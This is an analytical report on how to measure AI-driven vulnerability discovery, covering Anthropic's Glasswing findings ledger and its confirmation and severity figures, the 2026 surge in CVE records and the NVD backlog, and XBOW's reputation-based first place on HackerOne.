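The true positive rate is the number of confirmed findings divided by the number reviewed. Anthropic's version counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because normal use never reaches the faulty code. It therefore measures whether the bugs Claude describes are real, not whether they are new or useful to the maintainers.

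The reviewed findings probably aren't typical of the rest. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to human reviewers first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the confirmation rate may apply only to the best candidates. In November, 31,590 candidates had no outside review. The number of real bugs would be about 35,800 of the 37,966 candidates if the reviewed findings were representative, and 6,009 if none of the unreviewed candidates were real.

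Garrity (2026) doubted that Anthropic's true positive rate of 91.4% held even for the reviewed findings. His audit from about September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 ledger entries, of which Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. He thought it suspicious, given that rate, that withdrawn and duplicate entries together outnumbered the fixed ones. He also cited the data-transfer tool curl, where only one of five Mythos findings turned out to be a vulnerability.

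Comparing the 245 withdrawals with the 202 fixes is a weak argument, because another 2,096 entries were still waiting for a fix and may be just as real as the fixed ones. The withdrawals make up 9.0% of the whole ledger, close to the 8.6% of reviewed findings that the firms had rejected.

That match doesn't confirm Anthropic's rate, though. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, when the flaw duplicates a known issue, or when an edit to the details produces a new hash. A duplicate would still count as a true positive. The ledger also includes the direct reports that no firm had reviewed. The withdrawals would also be consistent with a somewhat higher or lower rate.

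Duplicates became a larger problem in the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted roughly 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals among the 7,349 ledger entries of 2 November. A "duplicate" here is an entry for a bug that Anthropic had already found. Duplicates aren't false alarms, but they made up 23% of the ledger. Three of Anthropic's totals fell when it stopped counting them as reported. If the same share of the 37,966 candidates were duplicates, removing them would cut the total by about 8,500.

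VulnCheck also asked how the true positive rate could have risen to 94.2% with so many duplicates and withdrawals. The dashboard's figures are a better reason to question that rise. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August and confirmed 4,576, leaving 432 unconfirmed. By 2 November they had reviewed another 1,368, yet the unconfirmed total had fallen to 367.

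New reviews can't reduce the number of old rejections, so either the firms changed some verdicts or Anthropic removed some rejected findings from the count, perhaps after withdrawing them. Removing them would raise the rate without any improvement in the model. Even if all 1,368 new findings had been real, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. Anthropic's notes on changes to the dashboard explain the three totals that fell, but not this discrepancy. The effect is a few percentage points at most, so it doesn't change the conclusion that most of the reviewed findings were real.

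### Overstated severity

Claude has been less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In the September audit, Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Help Net Security reports that Echo got a similar result from 27 flaws with CVE records. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments. The ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and Mythos had overstated the severity of 13. One of those 13 was in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks. Mythos rated the flaw critical because an attacker could control other users' tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks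 they knew about.

Anthropic replies that maintainers often apply severity rules specific to their project, which Claude can't access when it rates a flaw. This explanation is plausible and fits the Temporal case. But the firms that Anthropic hired also lowered some of Claude's ratings. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical as real, and 1,094 as high or critical. About three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than Mythos had rated them.

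The November dashboard shows closer agreement between Claude and the firms, which gave the same rating as Claude to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Of the 1,430 that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms put 1,373 (96%) in one of those two categories, compared with 69% of the real flaws in May. Claude's ratings may have improved, but selection probably explains much of the difference. The comparison includes only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to be included.

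The overall agreement rate also doesn't show that agreement was lowest for Claude's "critical" ratings. The firms upheld only 170 of those 302 ratings, or 56%, and lowered most of the others to "high". When Claude and the firms disagreed, Claude's rating was higher three times as often as it was lower. Garrity complained that the ledger leaves out the CVSS factors behind each rating, so readers can't tell whether Claude misjudged, for example, how much access an attacker needs or how much damage the attack would do.

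The claim of thousands of serious flaws probably holds after these corrections. In May, Mythos had rated 6,202 open-source candidates high or critical, and Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of them to be confirmed. Garrity's percentages imply that maintainers upheld at most about 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. Multiplying the 6,202 by that share, and by the 90.6% of reviewed candidates that proved real, gives about 3,100. Removing 23% as duplicates leaves about 2,400. This assumes that the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones, and they may well be worse.

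### Mismatched totals

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". This was partly because many of the reports were only weeks old in May. Most open-source maintainers are also volunteers, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic probably also failed to count some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

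Anthropic's own figures also disagreed, which those reasons don't explain. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the dashboard showed 88 advisories while the ledger showed only 27 fixed findings. The FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to introduce Mythos was missing from the ledger, although Anthropic has since added it to the dashboard's list of CVE records. In September, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202.

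An embargo can account for some of this, since Anthropic waits before publishing the details of a patched flaw and may know about many fixes that the public entries don't show yet. But Garrity also found 70 CVE records in one of the site's lists and 82 in the main ledger, and 49 GitHub advisories in one place and 77 in another. Secrecy is a poor explanation for differences between public lists. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not checked it enough.

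The delays were Anthropic's responsibility too. In July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the ledger still had its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, but the promised public check was late for many findings, and the missing entries made the ledger less useful for its intended purpose.

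Critics can also misread these numbers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that Glasswing had led to only 217 fixes in seven months. That is the number of ledger entries marked as fixed on 2 November, so it is better read as the number of fixes Anthropic had made public in the ledger. The dashboard listed 629 patched flaws on the same day, which is better read as the number Anthropic knew about. Since late August, the ledger's count had risen by 15 and the dashboard's by 208.

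By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, eleven times as many as in April. The dashboard shows fewer, 230, because it counts only findings in its ledger, while VulnCheck tracks everything attributable to the company.

### Human review as the bottleneck

Anthropic attributes the small public record to independent human review, which it calls "the rate limiting step". Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) repeated the point in October, when the company had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000.

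The figures support this. Between late August and 2 November, Claude added about 11,800 candidates while the firms reviewed about 1,400. At that pace, the firms would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even if Claude found nothing new. But review isn't the only constraint. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says it also has many confirmed bugs it has lacked the capacity to report.

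A shortage of reviewers is a good explanation for the gap between candidates and CVE records, but it doesn't make the unreviewed candidates any more likely to be real. One response is a service Anthropic launched in October, which scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. VulnCheck objects that this shifts validation work to the maintainers.

Waiting also makes findings less valuable. Garrity's September audit identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and his June audit mentioned an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) links the risk of such rediscoveries to a policy change that Anthropic announced on 16 November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)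 cuts the usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the new deadlines apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Outsiders will then be able to check each reported finding sooner, but the deadline is counted from when Anthropic sends the report.

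### Commercial interests

Anthropic, VulnCheck and Echo, which checked the 27 severity ratings, all sell security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that the successor to Mythos Preview was available in Claude Security, its tool for scanning customers' code. Large counts of serious flaws help sell such a tool. VulnCheck sells information that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if customers believe most newly found flaws don't matter much.

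These interests are a reason to prefer numbers that other people can reproduce. Anyone can check Garrity's totals by recounting the ledger, but nobody outside Anthropic and its six firms can check the 94.2%, because the dashboard gives only the totals of reviewed and confirmed findings and doesn't list the ones the firms rejected.

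## The 2026 rise in CVE counts and the limits of the databases

Searching CVE records for one company's name misses flaws whose finders never mentioned an AI tool, so a broader approach is to track the total number of records. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset drawn from the CVE Program's public files, contains 106,057 records for January to November 2026, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025.

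AI is probably the main reason for such a large jump. But the total doesn't measure how much the models have improved, because it also rises when more people search, when vendors publish more of their own bugs and when CNAs clear old backlogs. The people who process the records are also overloaded, which affects how many entries appear and how many have a severity rating.

### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI (2026) tried to exclude "noisy submissions from less reputable sources" by counting only CVE records from 21 established organisations. Seventeen are large vendors such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and the other four are Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL. Epoch also limited the count to flaws of high or critical severity (a CVSS score of at least 7.0). In June 2026 the 21 organisations published more than 3.5 times as many of these flaws as in their busiest month before Anthropic announced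 Mythos Preview.

In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) put the June figure at about 1,550 and July's at about 2,500, roughly five times the old record. The multiple for June fell to "more than 3" because severity ratings can change after publication, and such revisions had raised the old record from about 440 to about 490. Poleg (2026), in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, found a similar rise in separate data from the NVD. For 20 of the same 21 organisations, high-severity flaws rose from 433 in July 2025 to 2,363 in July 2026.

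The choice of organisations matters a lot. Epoch's dataset also has monthly figures for all CNAs:

| Month | All CVE records | High or critical | No severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 3,672 | 1,359 | 283 |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 | 139 |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 4,125 | 273 |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 7,045 | 691 |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 | 866 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 | 1,493 |

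Across all CNAs, the record before the Mythos announcement was 2,926, in March. June was only 1.4 times as high, and even October, the highest month so far, was 2.9 times as high. Epoch's finding isn't wrong, but its figure of 3.5 doesn't measure the growth in serious flaws across all software. A sample of large vendors is a sensible place to look for an early effect, because Apple, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners with early access to Mythos.

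### Why the counts rose

The explanation most relevant to capability claims is that newer models find flaws that people and older tools missed. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to searching with AI. The credits in CVE records can't confirm this. Garrity could attribute 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, when CNAs published 11,313 more records than in the same period of 2025. Credited AI finds would therefore explain less than a tenth of the increase. The real share is probably much larger, because the credits leave out many AI finds.

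Old forecasts give a rough idea of what would have happened without the new models. Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135 CVE records for 2026 without accounting for Mythos, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). By the end of November, the actual number was already 51% above his forecast. But the forecast implied growth of about 46% over 2025, so part of the rise would have happened anyway.

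The spike may also partly reflect greater interest in finding bugs, as Epoch concedes. The publicity around Mythos gave many security teams a reason to scan code that nobody had examined in years, where even a mediocre tool will find something. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) makes a similar point about open-source projects that are only now getting sustained attention. According to AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026), GitHub told VulnCheck that its own increase, 476% by mid-May, was spread over many reporters and projects. More people searching, better tools, or both could explain that pattern.

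Vendors do much of the searching themselves. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 in the same month and credited AI discovery. This explanation overlaps with the first, but a vendor has private source code, test systems and engineers who know the product, so its total reflects those resources as well as the model.

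Vendors also decide which of the bugs they find internally get a CVE record. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer who posts as gregkh, complained that other vendors report "just the ones that they feel like submitting". If a vendor starts publishing bugs that it used to fix quietly, its CVE count rises even if it finds no more bugs than before.

Some of the growth comes from record-keeping. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) cites two figures from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. GitHub's security advisories rose 449% from the year before. VulnCheck's assignments as a "CNA of last resort", which numbers flaws that no other CNA covers, rose 3,119% as it worked through a backlog of old flaws. Epoch's list of 21 is useful here because it leaves out VulnCheck and counts GitHub only for GitHub's own products. But it includes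 Linux, and Jericho (2026) points out in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* that Linux developers often publish nothing for days or weeks and then release a large batch.

Inaccurate publication dates also cause errors in monthly figures. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program, has admitted that 87% of its own recent records have inaccurate publication timestamps (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). MITRE isn't among Epoch's 21 organisations, so this affects the wider monthly totals more than Epoch's headline result.

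Different data would be needed to test each explanation:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Better models | Results from old and new models on the same code, with the same budget |
| More people looking | Working hours and computing spent on searches each month |
| Vendors auditing their own code | Whether each flaw's finder worked for the vendor |
| Changed reporting habits | When somebody found each flaw, and each CNA's rules for what gets a record |

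Companies keep most of this private. Outsiders could still compare vendors that had early access to the strongest models with similar vendors that did not, before and after April. If a gap opened between the two groups, it would be evidence that the models mattered.

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examines CNAs one at a time. Only 24 of the 100 most prolific had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. Using a statistical model, the company also found that growth across the whole database had accelerated in October 2022, before AI could have been responsible. The post criticises people who pick a set of CNAs, add up their counts and declare an AI spike.

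The warning about the 21-organisation figure is fair, but the count did rise, even if the rise was concentrated in 24 CNAs. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security presented a CNA-level analysis at a CVE Program forum on 30 July, and the monthly total has risen by about three-quarters since then. A CNA's count may have stayed flat because it received no more reports than before, or because it had nobody to process them.

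### Which flaws attackers used

Some people prefer to judge flaws found by AI by whether attackers have used them. Garrity combined a list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, then compared the combined 1,061 flaws with VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% for all flaws.

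These two rates are not quite comparable. Garrity calculated the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws newly added to the catalogue in the half-year by the number of CVE records published in it, although attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Leaving out the older flaws would make the comparison stricter and lower the general rate. With only fourteen cases, the results are also compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so the study can rule out a large difference but not a moderate one.

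Even a perfect comparison would reveal little about the finder's ability, because attackers choose flaws for their own reasons. About a third of the 495 were in content management systems such as WordPress, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The next largest group was in devices at the edge of company networks, which attackers can also reach over the internet. A deep flaw that an AI system finds in an obscure library may therefore never enter the catalogue, while a simple bug in a popular WordPress plug-in may enter it within days. Successful defence also keeps the number down, because if a vendor ships a fix before anybody else knows about the flaw, attackers can only target users who are slow to update.

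The 1.3% is also provisional. Among the flaws added to VulnCheck's catalogue in the half-year, the median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 80 days. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), Glasswing began in April and the comparable programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI in May. Flaws found since the May launches had been public for less than three months when Garrity reported in July, so attackers may not have exploited some of them yet. The number for this group can rise as evidence comes in but is unlikely to fall.

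Later counts do show more exploitation. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of exploited flaws by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 in its 2025 count. CVE records for the first eleven months of the year rose by 150% from 2025 to 2026, so exploitation has grown much more slowly than disclosure.

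Neither count separates flaws found with AI from other flaws. Google's researchers also think attackers may be using AI to turn published patches into working attacks. If so, part of the increase reflects the attackers' tools, not who found the flaws.

### What the NVD adds, and stopped adding

A CVE record can contain very little information. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, copies each new record within about an hour. Its analysts then add a severity score, a category for the underlying programming error, links to further information, and a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. NIST calls this enrichment. Security tools use the product list to check automatically whether a company runs vulnerable software.

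CVE submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. On 15 April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every record. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use, flaws in software used by the US federal government, and flaws in "critical software". The last category includes operating systems, web browsers and remote access tools (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*).

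NIST also set aside the unprocessed records from before March 2026. This backlog held over 27,000 records at the end of 2025. NIST may return to them as resources allow, and users can request an analysis by email. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one.

The announcement came eight days after the one about Mythos, but the backlog predates both. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces it to February 2024, when NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse and processing almost stopped. CISA had also ended its funding, which covered about half of the NVD's budget in fiscal year 2023. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more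 than 5,000 in a month.

The inspector general found that NIST had no strategic plan for the database and had spent about $200,000 duplicating CISA's work. Analysts had also taken more than one weekday to enrich 34% of a group of 226 flaws that attackers were already using. NIST accepted all the recommendations but suggested that the evaluation was incomplete. Even at its best monthly pace, NIST could have handled less than a third of the records that CNAs published in November 2026.

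The same evaluation tested how consistent severity scores are by having two specialists independently score each of 69 randomly chosen flaws. They chose the same set of CVSS factors for only eight. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check their scores. Different factors can produce similar scores, so the specialists would have agreed more often on whether a flaw was "high" or "medium". But a difference of a few tenths of a point can move a flaw across the 7.0 threshold for Epoch's count.

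The inspector general recommended that NIST do less scoring, partly because NIST had offered no evidence that CNAs' scores were biased. This makes sense for an agency short of staff, but anyone using the database to measure AI loses an independent check. NIST dropped the NVD's second score just before the counts rose sharply.

In Epoch's data, 44% of the rated flaws in 2025 were high or critical, and the share reached 61% in August 2026 before falling to 51% in November. AI may have been finding more serious flaws, reports written with AI may have exaggerated the severity of flaws, or CNAs may have processed the serious ones first. Routinely scoring flaws a second time would have helped to test for exaggeration.

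### Money and staff at the CVE Program

CISA's contract with MITRE to run the CVE Program nearly expired in April 2025. CISA stepped in at the last minute, but the near-expiry led to an effort to set up an independent CVE Foundation. In August 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official, told a security conference that the programme was financially sound and "will find a way to scale", according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

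Other officials were less confident. Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft said that vulnerabilities were arriving "at an AI pace" while people still processed them "at a human scale". Katie Noble of Intel, a board member, doubted that the programme could keep up. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE records by then, and CISA's team had between 360 and 400 cases open at a time.

Madison Ficorilli of GitHub described how this pressure can lower standards. Many AI-generated reports in early 2026 were obviously wrong. Later reports were mostly valid, but the wrong ones were convincing enough that a maintainer might decide a report "looks valid enough" and fix the supposed flaw without proving it exists. If a CVE record follows, the database gains an entry nobody has properly confirmed.

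The programme has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CNAs, so they can assign identifiers to flaws their models find in certain software. This could shorten the queue. But when the software belongs to somebody else, the companies can now issue records that would usually have to come from an outside body. Readers will have to check who assigned each record before treating it as an outside judgement of the company's claim.

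Both agencies are looking for longer-term fixes. In August, NIST asked the public for suggestions on modernising the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

### How a queue distorts the count

When reports arrive faster than people can check them, the number of entries depends on the reviewers as much as on the finders:

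*entries per month = the smaller of (valid reports waiting) and (reviewers' hours for valid reports ÷ hours per report)*

Suppose a CNA's reviewers have 2,000 hours a month and need two hours for each report, so they can process at most 1,000 reports. If AI tools raise the number of valid reports from 800 a month to 4,000, CVE entries rise only from 800 to 1,000. If false reports then take up half of the reviewers' time, entries fall to 500, fewer than before the tools arrived. If the CNA doubles its staff, entries double even if the AI hasn't improved.

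In notes from its July forum, the CVE Program (2026) summarises a survey in which participants described triage as the main bottleneck and reported backlogs in publishing CVE records. Some had seen incoming reports grow tenfold or more, while the number of records published in July was 2.6 times that of a year earlier. The participants volunteered their answers, so a tenfold increase may not be typical. Backlogs also make it hard to link a rise in published records to the release of a particular model, because a record published in October may describe a flaw found in June.

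The slowdown in the most recent months is hard to interpret. The monthly CVE total grew by 22% in September, 14% in October and 1% in November. AI tools may have already found the easy vulnerabilities, or CNAs may have reached the limit of what they can process. The time of year may also matter, since the total for November 2025 was 29% lower than October's.

Missing severity ratings also distort the counts of high and critical flaws. The number of these flaws appeared to fall by 497 between October and November 2026, but the number of unrated records rose by 627. If the unrated flaws in each month were as serious as the rated ones, the real fall was about 200. Comparisons with earlier years are distorted more, because 61% of records had no rating in June 2022. A chart of high and critical flaws that starts in that month will exaggerate the growth since.

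The gaps probably vary between products as well. Nearly 80% of the CVE Program's participants were supplying severity scores by August 2025, and CISA adds some of the missing ones. Where neither supplies a score, NIST's new priorities make it more likely to score a flaw in a browser or an operating system than one in a little-known library. If two AI systems found equally serious flaws, the one searching lesser-known software could get less credit in a count of high and critical records.

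## XBOW's first place on the HackerOne leaderboard

Unlike a CVE record, a bug bounty requires the software's owner to decide whether a finding is worth paying for. On 24 June 2025 the security start-up XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, this was the first time an autonomous penetration tester, a program that attacks systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses, had done so.

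HackerOne confirmed the ranking, but the leaderboard ranks hackers by reputation points, which they can earn even from programmes that pay nothing. XBOW had submitted about a thousand reports, and the programmes had accepted roughly half of those they had judged.

### Reputation, impact and money

Besides bug bounty programmes, HackerOne hosts vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports without paying. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker starts with 100 points and gains 7 for each report a programme accepts. Some duplicates earn 2 points. An "informative" report, which a programme reads but doesn't treat as a flaw needing a fix, earns nothing. A hacker loses 5 points for a report that doesn't apply and 10 for spam.

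A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average bounty. It earns 50 if it is at least one standard deviation above the average, 25 if it is above average by less than that, 15 if it is up to one standard deviation below, and 10 if it is lower still. A $1,000 bounty can therefore earn 50 points in a programme that usually pays little and 10 in one that usually pays much more.

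HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* describes two further scores. Signal is the average reputation per report, which reflects how often a hacker's reports are valid. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50, and is meant to reflect severity. HackerOne added them because, as its *Expanding Reputation* acknowledges, reputation alone sometimes hid the difference between quality and quantity.

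Three hypothetical hackers show how far the rankings can diverge. The example assumes that B's bounties are below the programme's average by less than one standard deviation and that C's are above it by more than one.

| Hacker | Accepted reports | Reputation gained | Impact | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, all in unpaid programmes | 700 | None | $0 |
| B | 20, each paid $8,000 where the average is $10,000 | 440 | 15 | $160,000 |
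| C | 5, each paid $5,000 where the average is $1,500 | 285 | 50 | $25,000 |

A leads on reputation, B on money and C on Impact. The main leaderboard would put A first. According to HackerOne, this leaderboard resets every three months, so a new account doesn't have to catch up with points others earned over years.

### What happened to XBOW's reports

XBOW said it had submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities and gave the outcomes to date, which add up to 1,044.

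| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (130 resolved, 303 triaged) | 433 | 41% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |

Programmes had ruled on 886 of these reports and accepted 49%. Duplicates usually describe real flaws that somebody else reported first, and counting them as correct raises the figure to 72%. XBOW's post says programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue, but its own breakdown contradicts this.

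The post doesn't give a start date for the total, but it gives severity ratings for the preceding 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Most of the reports therefore seem to date from the spring of 2025. A third of the ratings were high or critical. However, there are 885 ratings and only 433 accepted reports, so over half the ratings must belong to reports that were duplicates, rejected or still undecided. The accepted reports could have a quite different mix of severities.

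### How XBOW found and confirmed flaws

XBOW began by choosing targets. HackerOne had hundreds of thousands, so XBOW used language models and some manual work to extract each programme's rules. (One programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners.) A scoring system then picked out promising websites, and other software grouped near-identical sites so that the AI wouldn't keep testing copies of the same one.

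The AI then looked for flaws and tried to exploit them. For each suspected flaw, a separate check that XBOW calls a validator tested whether the attack worked. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser, an automated browser opened the page and checked whether the code had run. XBOW's security team reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required.

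Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an XBOW researcher and New York University professor, credited the system's success to fixed checks that don't rely on a language model, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW's own post, however, says that some validators used a language model.

The validators matter because real flaws are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false reports than correct ones. Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 pages, of which 100 have a flaw. It finds 80 of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 pages, or 198. Only 29% of its 278 reports would be correct. If a validator then passes 95% of the correct reports and 1% of the false ones, 78 reports remain, of which 76 are correct.

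HackerOne's scoring makes the difference larger. If programmes accepted the real flaws and marked the rest "not applicable", the unfiltered reports would earn 560 points and lose 990, a net loss of 430, while the filtered ones would gain a net 522. The check also saved programmes work at a time when they were receiving many convincing but false AI-generated reports.

A validator can confirm that an attack works, but not that the flaw is new or matters to the programme. This probably explains many of XBOW's 208 duplicates and 209 informative reports. XBOW says many of the informative reports fell under exclusions, such as policies against reporting flaws in third-party software.

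Validation also favours certain kinds of flaw. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the flaws these systems find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and to confirm with a program. A refund process that customers can abuse is harder to check automatically, because the software may be working exactly as programmed.

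### The case against the ranking

In 2026 a former security researcher who was building a company in the same field argued that XBOW's announcement had misled outsiders. The criticism had four main parts, and the evidence for them varies.

The best-supported point is that XBOW led in reputation, not earnings. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins describes the first place as "measured by reputation", which is consistent with the platform's rules. TechSpot reported that XBOW had nearly 25% more reputation than its closest human rival.

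The critic also wrote, based on a reading of XBOW's HackerOne profile, that XBOW had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since opening its account in February 2024. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, did not give CyberScoop a total but said that earnings were below the cost of running the system. His statement is consistent with a low figure but does not confirm it.

The claim that about 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting is weaker, because the critic was repeating a friend's social media post. The friend had reportedly used the leaderboard's category rankings. HackerOne does rank hackers by reputation gained from cross-site scripting, so the method could work. XBOW's post lists many other kinds of flaw, including ones that let an attacker run code on a server, but doesn't give a count for each.

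Finally, the critic said that most of the programmes were unpaid. According to XBOW's post, most of the 303 triaged reports went to disclosure programmes, which partly supports this claim. At least 152 of the 433 accepted reports (35%) therefore earned reputation with no prospect of a bounty.

HackerOne judged that XBOW's work leaned towards low and medium severity. Prins told CyberScoop that tools of this kind "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. The article cites a "reputation score of around 17", but this is almost certainly the Impact score, because nobody could lead the board with 17 reputation points. A hacker might get an Impact of 17 from bounties close to each programme's average. HackerOne's business depends on human hackers, which gives it a reason to stress what they do better, but two-thirds of XBOW's severity ratings were medium or low, which is consistent with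 HackerOne's assessment.

De Moor rejected the low-severity description and promised examples of more complex bugs. XBOW had already mentioned a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' product for connecting to company networks. The flaw affected more than 2,000 hosts. On 30 June XBOW described another such flaw in Akamai's CloudTest, and that flaw has its own CVE record. These cases show that the system could find more than trivial flaws, but not how often it did.

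De Moor also defended the word "autonomous," saying that people chose the target and perhaps supplied login details, and the system did the rest until the final review. That describes the search fairly, but engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts, and the public record doesn't show how many weak findings the reviewers removed.

### HackerOne's new categories

On 5 August 2025, HackerOne announced separate rankings for individuals and for groups, which it called "AI-powered collectives". Prins explained that XBOW was a company with several employees and venture funding, and that plenty of individual hackers used AI too. The split makes the competition fairer to people working alone, but a hacker on the individual board may still have used AI.

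HackerOne's *Leaderboards* explains that visitors can also choose to see only paid programmes. A separate ranking in HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* multiplies reputation by the hacker's Signal and Impact percentiles. A hacker with 1,000 points, a Signal percentile of 90% and an Impact percentile of 40% would score 360. Another with 500 points, the same Signal percentile and an Impact percentile of 95% would rank higher, with a score of about 428.

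Other companies' leaderboards would have counted XBOW's reports differently from the start. Bugcrowd counts points only from paid programmes, and it gives 40 points for a flaw in its most serious category and 5 for one in its fourth. Google's *0x0A Leaderboard* ranks people by the total rewards they have received.

XBOW soon stopped competing. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) announced on 18 August that the system had reached first place worldwide for the second quarter and that the company would now focus on testing customers' software before release. The critic later pointed out that mostly the same freelancers as before topped the leaderboards in 2026. Because XBOW had withdrawn, this is weak evidence about what its system could do by then.

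### The $250,000 Chrome attack

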